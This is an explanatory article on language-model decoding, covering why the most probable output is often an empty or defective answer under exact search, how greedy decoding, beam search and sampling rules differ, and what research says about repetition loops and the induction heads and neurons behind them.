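# Why the most probable sequence differs from what language models typically sample

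## How a language model assigns probabilities and how an output is chosen

A language model is a computer program, today almost always a large neural network, that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. In chatbots, translation systems and coding assistants, a second, much simpler procedure uses these probabilities to choose the words that appear on the screen. It can aim for the single most probable text, or it can draw a text at random, with more probable texts drawn more often. These two methods often give quite different results, and the most probable text is not always better than a random one.

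In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used MarianMT, a Chinese-to-English translation model, to translate a headline about a bombing that killed four people in a Thai tourist area. They ran an exact search, which always finds the most probable output, and it returned an empty translation with a log-probability of −7.91. Among outputs of exactly twelve tokens (roughly, word pieces), the most probable was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people.", a usable translation with a log-probability of −9.60. If these are natural logarithms, the empty translation has a probability of about 1 in 2,700 and the twelve-token one about 1 in 14,800.

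The blank is more probable than any other single output, yet someone drawing translations at random from this model would need some 2,700 draws, on average, to see it once. The rest of the probability is spread over other outputs. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from their own models, which translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and judged the quality of the draws to be reasonable. For most sentences, none of the draws was blank. For the others, the blank appeared 1.2 times per 1,000 draws on average.

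### From tokens to the probability of a text

A language model's input and output are sequences of tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. The list of available tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed in advance and has between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand entries. The network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary based on all the text so far, including the user's prompt or, in translation, the source sentence. The softmax function then turns these scores into next-token probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1.

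The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which carries no text and marks where a text ends. The model gives it a next-token probability at every step, like any other token. From here on, a sequence means a complete text, represented as a string of tokens that ends with the end-of-sequence token. The shortest sequence is the blank translation, which consists of only that token.

To get from next-token probabilities to the probability of a whole sequence, one multiplies. This is the chain rule. For a prompt x and a sequence of n tokens y₁ to yₙ, the last of them the end-of-sequence token,

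P(y₁ y₂ … yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook, draw this as a tree. The prompt is the root, every branch adds one token, and every complete text is a path. The path for "cats are playful." multiplies the probability of "cats" as a first token, of "are" after "cats", of "playful" after "cats are", of the full stop after that, and finally of stopping there.

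Softmax never produces a probability of exactly 1, so each factor is below 1 and every added token makes the product smaller, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. The blank translation has a single factor, while a twelve-token sentence has about a dozen and can match the blank's probability only if nearly all of them are large.

### Surprisal, entropy and the mode

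Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers usually work with logarithms. The surprisal of a token or a sequence is the negative logarithm of its probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a nearly certain token has almost none. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprisal of a sequence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. If the log probabilities above use natural logarithms, the blank translation of the Thai headline has a surprisal of 11.4 bits and the twelve-token translation has 13.9 bits.

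Entropy is the average surprisal of draws from a distribution. In symbols,

H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

with the sum running over all sequences y. A model that always produced the same sequence would have an entropy of 0, and one that chose evenly among eight would have an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy is high where many different outputs are possible, and in translation the number of possible outputs can be startling. When Eikema and Aziz added up the probabilities of all the distinct translations among their 1,000 draws, the total came on average to between 16% and 58% for sentences like those in the training data. For Nepali and Sinhala sentences from other sources it stayed below 1%.

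The mode is the single sequence with the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest surprisal. It can still have a low probability, because it only has to be more probable than any other single sequence. The blank translation of the Thai headline, for example, is the mode even though its probability is only about 0.04%.

### Decoding rules

At each step, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a procedure called a decoding rule chooses which token to use. Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that this choice is a decision problem separate from the modelling. Textbooks still tend to state the goal of decoding as finding the most probable output. Xiao and Zhu do so, but they also remark that sampling is now more common for open-ended text.

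Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, appends the most probable next token to the text, computes the new next-token probabilities, and repeats until it selects the end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. The same prompt gives the same output every time.

Beam search tracks several candidate outputs at once. Starting from an empty output, it extends every unfinished candidate by every token in the vocabulary at each step, computes the probability of each extended candidate with the chain rule, and keeps only the k most probable, where k is the beam width. It ranks finished candidates alongside the others but does not extend them. In the version that Stahlberg and Byrne describe, the search stops when the best candidate ends with the end-of-sequence token. Beam search with k = 1 is greedy decoding. Xiao and Zhu put the usual beam width for large language models at 2 to 5.

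Plain sampling, also called pure or ancestral sampling, draws each token at random, with a chance equal to the probability the model gives it. The sampler appends the token to the text, the model computes new probabilities, and the process repeats until the sampler draws the end-of-sequence token. By the chain rule, drawing one token at a time in this way produces each complete sequence with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. Plain sampling is therefore well suited to studying a model's distribution, but less obviously suited to producing a single good answer. In Eikema and Aziz's tests, single random translations scored between 0 and 14.4 points below beam search on METEOR, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation.

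The long tail of the vocabulary is part of the problem. At any step, tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they may have a few per cent. If the total is 3%, the figure Aboulalaâ uses as an illustration, a 500-token text would contain about fifteen tokens drawn from the tail, and each becomes part of the context for every later token. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) blamed this tail for the incoherent text that plain sampling produced from GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Three common adjustments reduce the tail's influence.

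Temperature is a number T that adjusts the next-token probabilities before sampling. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most probable tokens, and as T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution. At any temperature above 0, every token keeps a nonzero probability. Temperature adjusts one token's distribution at a time, and Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this differs from raising the probabilities of whole sequences to the same power.

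Top-k sampling cuts off the tail of the distribution by keeping only the k most probable next tokens. It rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and samples from them. Its weakness is that k stays fixed while the number of sensible continuations varies. For example, far fewer tokens make sense after "The capital of France is" than after "The story begins with".

Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p. This method ranks the possible next tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, for instance 0.95. It then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and draws a token from the set. The set may contain only one token when that token dominates, or hundreds when the distribution is flat.

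Suppose a model's vocabulary had only four tokens that could follow "The cat slept on the". The rules would change the chances of each as follows (rounded figures):

| Rule | mat | floor | sofa | roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
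| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

In practice, people combine these settings, usually applying temperature before truncation, so the temperature affects which tokens are kept. At temperature 2, the top three tokens have a combined probability of only 0.88, so a nucleus threshold of 0.9 includes "roof" again. At temperature 0.5, the top two already total 0.93, so the same threshold excludes "sofa".

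### Why greedy decoding can miss the mode

Greedy decoding takes the best token at every step, and it is tempting to conclude that it ends up with the best sequence. A small example, adapted from Karan and Du with the figures changed so that they sum to 1, shows why it need not. Imagine a model with two text tokens, a and b, that gives probability to only three sequences, each two tokens long before the end-of-sequence token:

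| Sequence | First token | Second token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.15 bits |
| ba | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 1.86 bits |
| bb | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 1.86 bits |

The mode is ab. Greedy decoding misses ab because it chooses the first token without considering the probabilities of the tokens that could follow. It picks b, which has probability 0.55, over a, which has 0.45. It can then produce only ba or bb, which each have probability 0.275. The 0.55 is the combined probability of these two sequences, and each is less probable than ab.

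Beam search with k = 2 finds the mode here. It keeps both a and b after the first step, extends them to ab, ba and bb, and returns ab. Plain sampling produces ab in 45% of draws. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 cannot produce ab, because b alone reaches the threshold at the first step and a is excluded.

With a realistic vocabulary, beam search fails for much the same reason as greedy decoding, though later and less often. The beginning of the most probable sequence drops out of the top k before later tokens can move that sequence ahead of the others. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that neither rule guarantees the most probable output. Trying every sequence is not feasible either. Stahlberg and Byrne observe that with a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe.

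One study measured how often greedy decoding and beam search miss the model's most probable output, the mode. It used an exact search that safely discards most of the possibilities, on 2,169 sentences that a model translated from English into German. Greedy decoding missed the mode for 73.6% of the sentences. Beam search with k = 10 missed it for 57.7%, and widening the beam to 100 only reduced this to 53.6%. Many practical systems also divide a candidate's log-probability by its length, so even a perfect search would not necessarily return the mode. Evidence about greedy output, beam search output or the mode therefore does not automatically apply to the other two.

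A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token across a large body of text. Post-training is further training, using examples, preferences or rewards, that makes a base model follow instructions or reason through problems. Base and post-trained models both produce next-token probabilities, so every decoding rule above applies to both.

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why a model's random samples can read well while its mode, the single most probable sequence, is blank or otherwise defective. Eikema and Aziz connect the difference to typicality, the idea that random samples almost always come from a large "typical set" of sequences with near-average surprisal, which may not include the mode. Yoshida and colleagues point to noise in the training data, especially rare bad examples that closely resemble one another. Stahlberg and Byrne treat blank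 translations as a learning error in which the network gives them too much probability.

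## Empty outputs found by exact search

Before anyone had counted how often the most probable translation was empty, researchers had found that neural translation systems could produce worse output when they searched more widely. In earlier statistical systems, a wider beam let the search examine more candidates and find more probable translations, which were usually better. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, varied the beam width of the University of Edinburgh's neural systems for eight language pairs and scored the results with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Beyond the best width, quality fell in almost every case, mainly because the translations got shorter. Dividing each candidate's log-probability by its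 length raised the best width to between 30 and 50 for most pairs, but quality still dropped at larger widths.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, widened the beam of a Russian-to-English system from 10 to 1,000. BLEU fell by more than 20 points. The output contained less than a third as many words as the correct translations, and 37.3% of the translations were blank. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) called this effect the "beam search curse".

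Two kinds of error could have been responsible. A search error occurs when the decoder fails to find the most probable sequence, and a model error occurs when the model gives a worse translation a higher probability than a better one. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019), a survey, explains that search seemed to be the weaker part because neural models score a whole sentence without the simplifying assumptions of older systems, while beam search examines only a small fraction of the possible outputs. But a wider beam should reduce search errors, and here it made the output worse. Determining how much each kind of error contributed required finding the most probable sequence for a large set of sentences.

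### How the search finds the mode

Stahlberg and Byrne found the mode, the most probable translation, with a depth-first search, which follows one partial translation as far as it can before backing up to try the next alternative. An ordinary beam search runs first and supplies a complete translation, whose probability becomes the lower bound. The depth-first search then extends partial translations one token at a time, multiplying the token probabilities, and abandons any whose product falls below the bound. Whenever it completes a translation more probable than the best so far, it raises the bound to that translation's probability. When no partial translations remain to extend, the best complete translation is the mode.

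The search finds the most probable output even though it skips almost all the others. Each added token lowers the probability, so no completion of a partial translation can be more probable than the partial translation itself. Suppose the search has found a complete translation with a probability of 1 in 5,000 and then reaches a partial one with a probability of 1 in 6,000. Every completion of the partial translation will have a probability below 1 in 6,000, so the search can discard them all without checking them.

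The same property keeps the search manageable. Different partial translations of the same length exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. In the Thai headline example, the blank has a probability of about 1 in 2,700, so at most about 2,700 partial translations of any given length can be at least that probable. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token openings, and the search can discard nearly all of them. Yoshida's doctoral thesis, *Making the Most of your Model* (2023), cites later work by Stahlberg and colleagues in which the search usually found a translation model's most probable output after visiting fewer than a million partial translations.

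Stahlberg and Byrne also had the search try the end-of-sequence token first at every step. The empty translation is therefore the first complete candidate it checks, which often raises the bound early. This order affects only the speed of the search. The pruning rule fails for scores that can improve as a text grows, such as log-probability divided by length, so for those scores they kept a separate bound for each length.

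### What it found in translation models

For 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences, the mode was the blank translation. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, against 30.3 for beam search with k = 10, and its output was only 6% as long as the human translations. Greedy decoding and beam search at that width produced no blanks at all. So the model was at fault, and search errors had been hiding it. The same happened with two other architectures and with a larger, highly tuned system:

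| Model | BLEU, beam search (k = 10) | Sentences where that beam search missed the mode | Sentences with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 28.6 | 58.4% | 47.7% |
| SliceNet (convolutional network) | 28.8 | 46.0% | 41.2% |
| Transformer, base size | 30.3 | 57.7% | 51.8% |
| Transformer, big | 31.7 | 32.1% | 25.8% |

Long sentences fared worst. With the base Transformer, almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens had an empty mode.

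A narrow beam misses the empty output because it compares it with other candidates too early. The empty output is complete after one step, when the other candidates are single tokens such as "The", each with only one factor in its probability. If ten of them are more probable than the empty output, a beam of 10 drops it. Many steps later, all the remaining candidates may be less probable than the empty output, but the search can no longer return it. A wider beam is more likely to keep the empty output until it is the most probable candidate, which explains at least part of the beam search curse.

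This search error would be easy to fix. Yoshida points out that the network already computes the probability of stopping at every step, so beam search could treat each of its partial translations as a finished candidate with no extra computation. Even a beam of 1 would then find the empty translation whenever it was the mode. Practitioners do not make this change because they do not want the outputs it would find.

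Stahlberg and Byrne next tested whether exact search still favored short translations when empty ones were ruled out. They barred translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence and searched again, on 73% of the test set. Many of the most probable translations that remained were still far too short, with a cluster at 30% to 50% of the source length. They then searched for the most probable translation of a fixed length. Fixing the length makes pruning much less effective, because a long translation has a low probability and so sets a low bound, and they gave up on any sentence that took more than a day on one processor. On the 48.3% of the test set used for this comparison, the most probable translation of the same length as the beam search output scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search. At the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9.

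Among outputs of a given length, beam search's failure to find the most probable one did not measurably reduce quality. Quality suffered when the search compared outputs of different lengths. Dividing log-probability by length brought exact search's outputs back to roughly the right length, but their score of 36.4 was still below plain beam search's. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that translation systems of this kind need "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they found highly unsatisfactory.

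### Blank answers from language models

Translation models might have been a special case, so Yoshida and colleagues ran the same search on the translation model MarianMT, using 2,002 Chinese sentences, and on four language models that continue a text or answer a prompt. One was a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), fine-tuned on five-sentence stories and tested on supplying the last sentence of 1,571 of them. The other three were LLaMA-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, and two post-trained versions of it: Alpaca, trained to follow instructions, and Guanaco, trained on conversations. These three received the same 1,000 requests from a public collection.

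A transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it does not have to recompute them. With the larger models, saving all of these results at every branching point would have used up the memory, because the search sometimes went hundreds of tokens deep. Yoshida and colleagues instead saved only the newest token's results at each point and rebuilt the rest when the search returned to try another continuation. This let them run the 7-billion-parameter models on a single graphics processor.

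All five models often had an empty mode. The last two columns give the approximate average probability of the empty output and the corresponding surprisal:

| Model | Task | Empty modes | Probability of the empty output | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Translation | 57.7% | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.3 bits |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Last sentence of a story | 28.7% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 11.1 bits |
| LLaMA-7B | Answering requests | 70.7% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.2 bits |
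| Alpaca | Answering requests | 16% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.8 bits |
| Guanaco | Answering requests | 7.7% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 18.6 bits |

(MarianMT's 57.7% matches the base Transformer's rate of missed modes in the earlier table only by coincidence.)

The story model gave the empty output about four times the probability that LLaMA-7B did, yet had an empty mode less than half as often. Its task calls for one short sentence, which can have a fairly high probability. LLaMA-7B was not trained to answer requests, and Yoshida notes that stopping immediately could be correct for the kind of web text it learned from, so its high rate of empty modes is weaker evidence of a flaw. Empty modes are harder to justify in Alpaca and Guanaco, because their post-training examples always contained a full response.

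Some of the non-empty modes were defective too. For 46 of the 1,000 requests, including "What is C++?", Alpaca's mode was a tag reading "nooutput". According to Yoshida's thesis, which spells it "noutput", the tag appears 28 times in Alpaca's 52,000 training examples. Guanaco's mode was often just part of the request, such as "guitar" for "How should I learn guitar?" LLaMA-7B's mode often repeated the request, once copying word for word a message telling the family to keep the cats away from a new puppy. When Yoshida excluded empty answers, 17.2% of LLaMA-7B's modes became "\end{code}", a fragment of typesetting code.

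Most of the non-empty modes from the two post-trained models were respectable, though. Yoshida randomly sampled ten from each model and judged nine of Alpaca's and eight of Guanaco's to be high quality, but some of Guanaco's had factual errors. LLaMA-7B did best on requests with a single short answer, such as the name of Google's email service, for which its mode was "Gmail".

### How a rare output can be the mode

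The table's value for LLaMA-7B, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, is the geometric mean probability of an empty answer over the 1,000 requests. For a request with that probability, plain sampling would return an empty answer about once in 9,000 draws, and 1,000 draws would have about a 10% chance of including at least one.

Now take a proper answer of 50 tokens, and suppose that each token has an average surprisal of 1 bit, as if the model faced a choice between two equally likely words at every step. Its probability is

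2⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶

which makes the blank about 120 billion times as probable as this particular answer. But there are a great many such answers. If every proper answer had this probability, about 10¹⁵ of them would share nearly all of the total, and random draws would almost always land on one of them. The blank is still the mode, since it is more probable than any one of them.

The empty output has a surprisal of 13.2 bits under LLaMA-7B, so at 1 bit per token, any answer of 14 tokens or more is less probable than the empty output. Guanaco gives the empty output about one forty-fourth of LLaMA-7B's probability, which adds only 5.4 bits and raises the threshold to 19 tokens. For a 50-token answer at this rate to be more probable than the empty output, a model would have to return the empty output less than once in about 10¹⁵ draws.

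The figure of one bit per token assumes an ordinary answer, but an empty output is the mode only if it is more probable than every other answer. For a question about how attentive listening to music can influence a person, Alpaca's mode was a sensible 19-word sentence about focus, stress and wellbeing. Its log-probability was −9.37, which corresponds to 13.5 bits if the logarithm is natural, or about 0.7 bits per word. That makes the sentence more probable than Alpaca's average empty output. This helps to explain why Alpaca's mode was empty for only 16% of requests, when a flat rate of 1 bit per token would make the empty output more probable than almost any answer longer than a sentence.

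The same calculation explains the effect of length. MarianMT had an empty mode more often for longer source sentences, although the probability of the empty output fell slightly, from about 10 in 100,000 for the shortest sentences to 9 in 100,000 for the longest. For the LLaMA models, empty modes were more common when the human-written reference answer was longer, and the probability of the empty output again stayed roughly level or fell. The story model showed no clear trend, probably because its outputs were all about the same length. The empty output became the mode more often because longer answers are individually less probable. Each added token at 1 bit halves the probability of a full answer, so the probability of the empty output would have to fall exponentially with length to stay below it.

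Length matters here mostly because longer texts usually involve more choices. When Yoshida asked Alpaca to recite the Declaration of Independence, the model's mode was the first 151 tokens of the preamble. There is only one correct wording, so each token is nearly certain. When the request was for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, Alpaca's mode was empty, although many good paragraphs would be shorter than 151 tokens. Yoshida also estimated the entropy of each model's answers from five random samples per request. For Alpaca and Guanaco, empty modes tended to occur only where this estimate was high. LLaMA-7B had empty modes even where it was fairly low.

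The arithmetic explains how an empty output with a probability of 1 in 9,000 can be the most probable output, but not why the model assigns it such a high probability. The noise and learning-error explanations differ on that point.

### Later models

No exact search on a model newer than LLaMA-7B and its variants appears to have been published. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation methods for large language models, still uses Stahlberg and Byrne's translation models as its example of exact search. Work on newer models uses approximations. *Uncertainty-Guided Likelihood Tree Search* (2024) treats the space of possible outputs as intractably large and searches it with a heuristic. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) branches systematically through the possible outputs of models including Meta's Llama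 3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters), but it completes each branch greedily, so it can miss the mode.

All the measured rates of empty modes come from models of 2018 to 2023, none larger than 7 billion parameters. Anyone with access to a newer model's next-token probabilities could do a partial check. The probability of an empty answer is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at the first step, which takes a single run of the network to compute. If any other answer is more probable, the mode for that prompt is not empty. Failing to find such an answer would not show that the mode is empty without an exact search.

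## Repetition under greedy and beam search

Greedy decoding and narrow beam searches rarely return an empty output, but on open-ended tasks such as continuing a story, they often repeat the same phrase until they reach the length limit.

Holtzman and colleagues documented this with GPT-2 Large, which has roughly 770 million parameters. They prompted it with up to 40 tokens from the start of web documents that OpenAI had held out of the training data. They generated 5,000 continuations with each decoding rule, stopping each one when the model produced its end token or the text reached 200 tokens.

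In the paper's lead example, beam search with k = 32 fell into a loop. With k = 64 or more, both GPT-2 Large and the bigger GPT-2 XL stopped immediately after the prompt, again producing an empty output. Plain sampling avoided both problems but drifted into text that had almost nothing to do with the prompt. In another example, it made up a word, "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird. Nucleus sampling did better on the same prompt, though it confused whales with birds.

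They then compared each rule's output with human text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among. A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens occurring at least three times. The last column, HUSE, is a score based partly on human ratings. The surprisal column converts their perplexities into bits:

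| Source of the text | Perplexity | Surprisal per token | Repetitive passages | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 3.6 bits | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.6 bits | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, k = 16 | 1.48 | 0.6 bits | 28.94% | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 4.5 bits | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 3.4 bits | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 2.8 bits | 0.78% | 0.19 |
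| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 1.8 bits | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 3.8 bits | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 3.7 bits | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Text from greedy decoding and beam search has about a sixth of the surprisal per token of human text. Because the model assigns this repetitive text a much higher probability per token than human writing, a failure to find probable enough text cannot explain the repetition. Beam search looks less repetitive than greedy decoding, and wider beams look less repetitive still, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute most of that trend to length. As the beam widened, the passages got steadily shorter, while the number of distinct three-token strings stayed about the same and far below the human figure.

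Twenty people rated how typical each of 200 passages per decoding rule seemed. HUSE combines these ratings with the model's probability for each text to measure how hard it is for a classifier to tell model text from human text, and higher scores are better. There are no scores for greedy decoding or beam search, so the ratings do not directly compare loops with other text. Top-k and nucleus sampling initially scored close to 0, even though people liked their output, because both rules give most tokens a probability of zero. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the unaltered distribution back in, so nucleus sampling's score of 0.97 is for a slightly different procedure from the one people use.

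### How a loop sustains itself

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. Using greedy decoding to continue an encyclopedia passage about a lunar crater, a model generated "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands." and then repeated the sentence. With two copies in the context, the model gave the words of a third copy a higher probability than before. Greedy decoding selected those words, and the third copy raised the probability of a fourth.

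To measure the effect, Xu and colleagues trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token on every pass. Over 90% of the tokens were more probable on the second pass than on the first. The average probability rose almost continuously over later passes, then levelled off. The share of tokens that were both more probable than on the first pass and the model's top choice followed the same pattern. Holtzman and colleagues had already seen the rise in probability in GPT-2 for the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length and even when they picked the phrases at random.

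Sentences that started out more probable rose in probability faster and reached higher levels. This makes greedy decoding more prone to the effect, because its sentences start out more probable than human ones. In the Wikipedia model's greedy continuations, 44.2% of four-word strings were duplicates, compared with 1.1% in the human text and 1.4% under nucleus sampling with p = 0.9.

A hypothetical example shows why sampling escapes repetition loops. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.5, the chance of sampling the whole sentence is about 1 in 1,000. If repetition raises each token's probability to 0.9, the chance of sampling another copy is 35%, and at 0.99 it is 90%. Even at 0.99, plain sampling would leave the loop after 100 tokens on average. Greedy decoding would stay in the loop as long as the repeated token remained the most probable, even if its probability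 were only 0.3.

In principle, the most probable next token can change after many repeats, and models do not always sustain long repetition. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied models that often broke off into unrelated text when asked to repeat a single word.

### Components that copy earlier text

Since even random tokens become more probable when repeated, the network must have some general way of copying. The best understood mechanism involves attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose a text contains "A B C" and later "A B". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how two kinds of head together predict C. At each position, a head in an early layer stores which token came just before, so the position of C stores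 the fact that B preceded it. At the second B, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, uses that information to locate C and raise its probability. These two heads are enough in a small two-layer model, but larger models use a more complicated mechanism.

The same heads help a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, so they are hard to remove without harming that ability. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to recognize patterned strings such as "XHXH". They then disabled the attention heads with the strongest induction behavior. Disabling three or more of the model's 1,024 heads cut the share of patterned letter strings it recognized by about 75%.

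Individual neurons also contribute to repetition. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters and looked for neurons that were more active in the 30 tokens after a loop began than in the 30 before. The strongest of these became more active as the loop went on. Switching such neurons off at the start of a loop reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Forcing them on made other texts loop. In one example, Google's Gemma-2B finished its current sentence and then copied text from before the intervention, which suggests that the neurons promote copying in general.

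Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a repeated pattern and then activate these neurons, which enforce the copying. The evidence for this order is indirect. In Gemma-2B the two kinds of component share some layers, but Hiraoka and Inui found no strong alignment in Pythia or LLaMA. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity into many separate features. In three models, amplifying certain features increased repetition and suppressing them reduced it.

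The broadest account of this kind is less secure. In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) claimed that induction heads cause loops by overpowering the other heads, but the first author withdrew the preprint in December 2025. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on it.

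### Continuing a loop may be a correct prediction

A participant in a public forum exchange argued that the rising probability is a reasonable inference rather than a malfunction. A human writer would not normally write the same sentence five times, so when a text already contains five copies, the best guess is that it belongs to some unusual, repetitive kind of document and that a sixth copy comes next.

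A small calculation supports this. Suppose one document in 10,000 is of a repetitive kind in which each sentence has a 90% chance of being the same as the last. In all other documents, suppose the chance is 0.02%, about the rate that Xu and colleagues report for human-written Wikipedia text. An ideal predictor that starts without knowing which kind of document it is reading would give these probabilities:

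| Immediate repeats so far | Probability that the document is repetitive | Probability of another repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 31% | 28% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 90% |

After that the probability stays at 90%. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, as in the measurements, although this predictor makes no errors. Repeated random tokens fit this explanation too, since they are even harder to explain as ordinary prose.

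This shows that an accurate model could behave this way, but it doesn't show that real models have the right probabilities. Xu and colleagues found some evidence that their model was biased toward repetition. They trained it further on artificially repeated sentences, penalizing it unless the probability of the repeated text fell with each copy. The share of duplicate four-word strings in greedy output dropped from 44.2% to 22.0%, and perplexity on human text improved slightly, from 25.68 to 24.33. If the original tendency to copy had been exactly right, suppressing it should not have improved predictions of human text. However, part of the gain may come from the extra training.

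Another participant objected that image generators and diffusion models, which do not write text strictly from left to right, seemed not to loop. However, *Context Tokens are Anchors*, a 2026 conference paper, has since reported repetition in diffusion-based models that handle text and images, though the repetition often appears when developers speed up the models by reusing stored intermediate results.

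### The first misstep

If continuing a loop is a sound prediction, we still need to explain how the text became repetitive in the first place. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) provide the most direct evidence on this in *Repetitions are not all alike*. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia, a family of openly available base models, continue each one greedily for up to 300 tokens. The output fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They then gave Pythia each repeated phrase written out twice, without the natural text that had come before it, so that the repetition was the only context.

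Both versions produced the same loops, with the probability rising each cycle. But in the loops that followed natural text, the model gave the phrase a high probability from the first cycle. In these loops, two attention heads that were active in both versions peaked only after about two cycles, while many other heads contributed from the start. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that something other than the copying mechanism starts the loop, and that copying contributes once there are repeats to copy. The high initial probability is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they selected prompts that loop under greedy decoding, which picks probable tokens anyway.

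Repetition may come partly from a bias in learning. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, argue that models learn simple repetitive patterns faster than other patterns and so overestimate how often tokens repeat. Another possible cause is repetition in the training text. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, describes how Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on datasets sorted by how repetitive they were and found that more repetitive data gave more repetitive output.

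Vera Zúñiga's own comparison suggests that training text is not the only factor. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added its most probable next token, showing it only the last two tokens each time. For four Pythia models, between 37% and 80% of the starts ended in a single token repeating forever. For three GPT-Neo models trained on the same text, at most 5% did, even though two of them usually reached the same token as Pythia, a line break, before continuing to other tokens. In related tests on six models, the effect disappeared for four of them once they were shown the last 16 tokens, so the result may not carry over to ordinary generation.

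In the forum exchange, the defender of the inference reading expected larger models to make the first misstep less often, because their next-token probabilities are more accurate. The other participant replied that GPT-3 seemed no better than GPT-2 and that nucleus sampling was hiding the problem, but neither had measurements. Mahaut and Franzon cite Ivgi and colleagues (2024), who found that smaller models were more likely to repeat themselves when uncertain, while larger and longer-trained models more often made things up.

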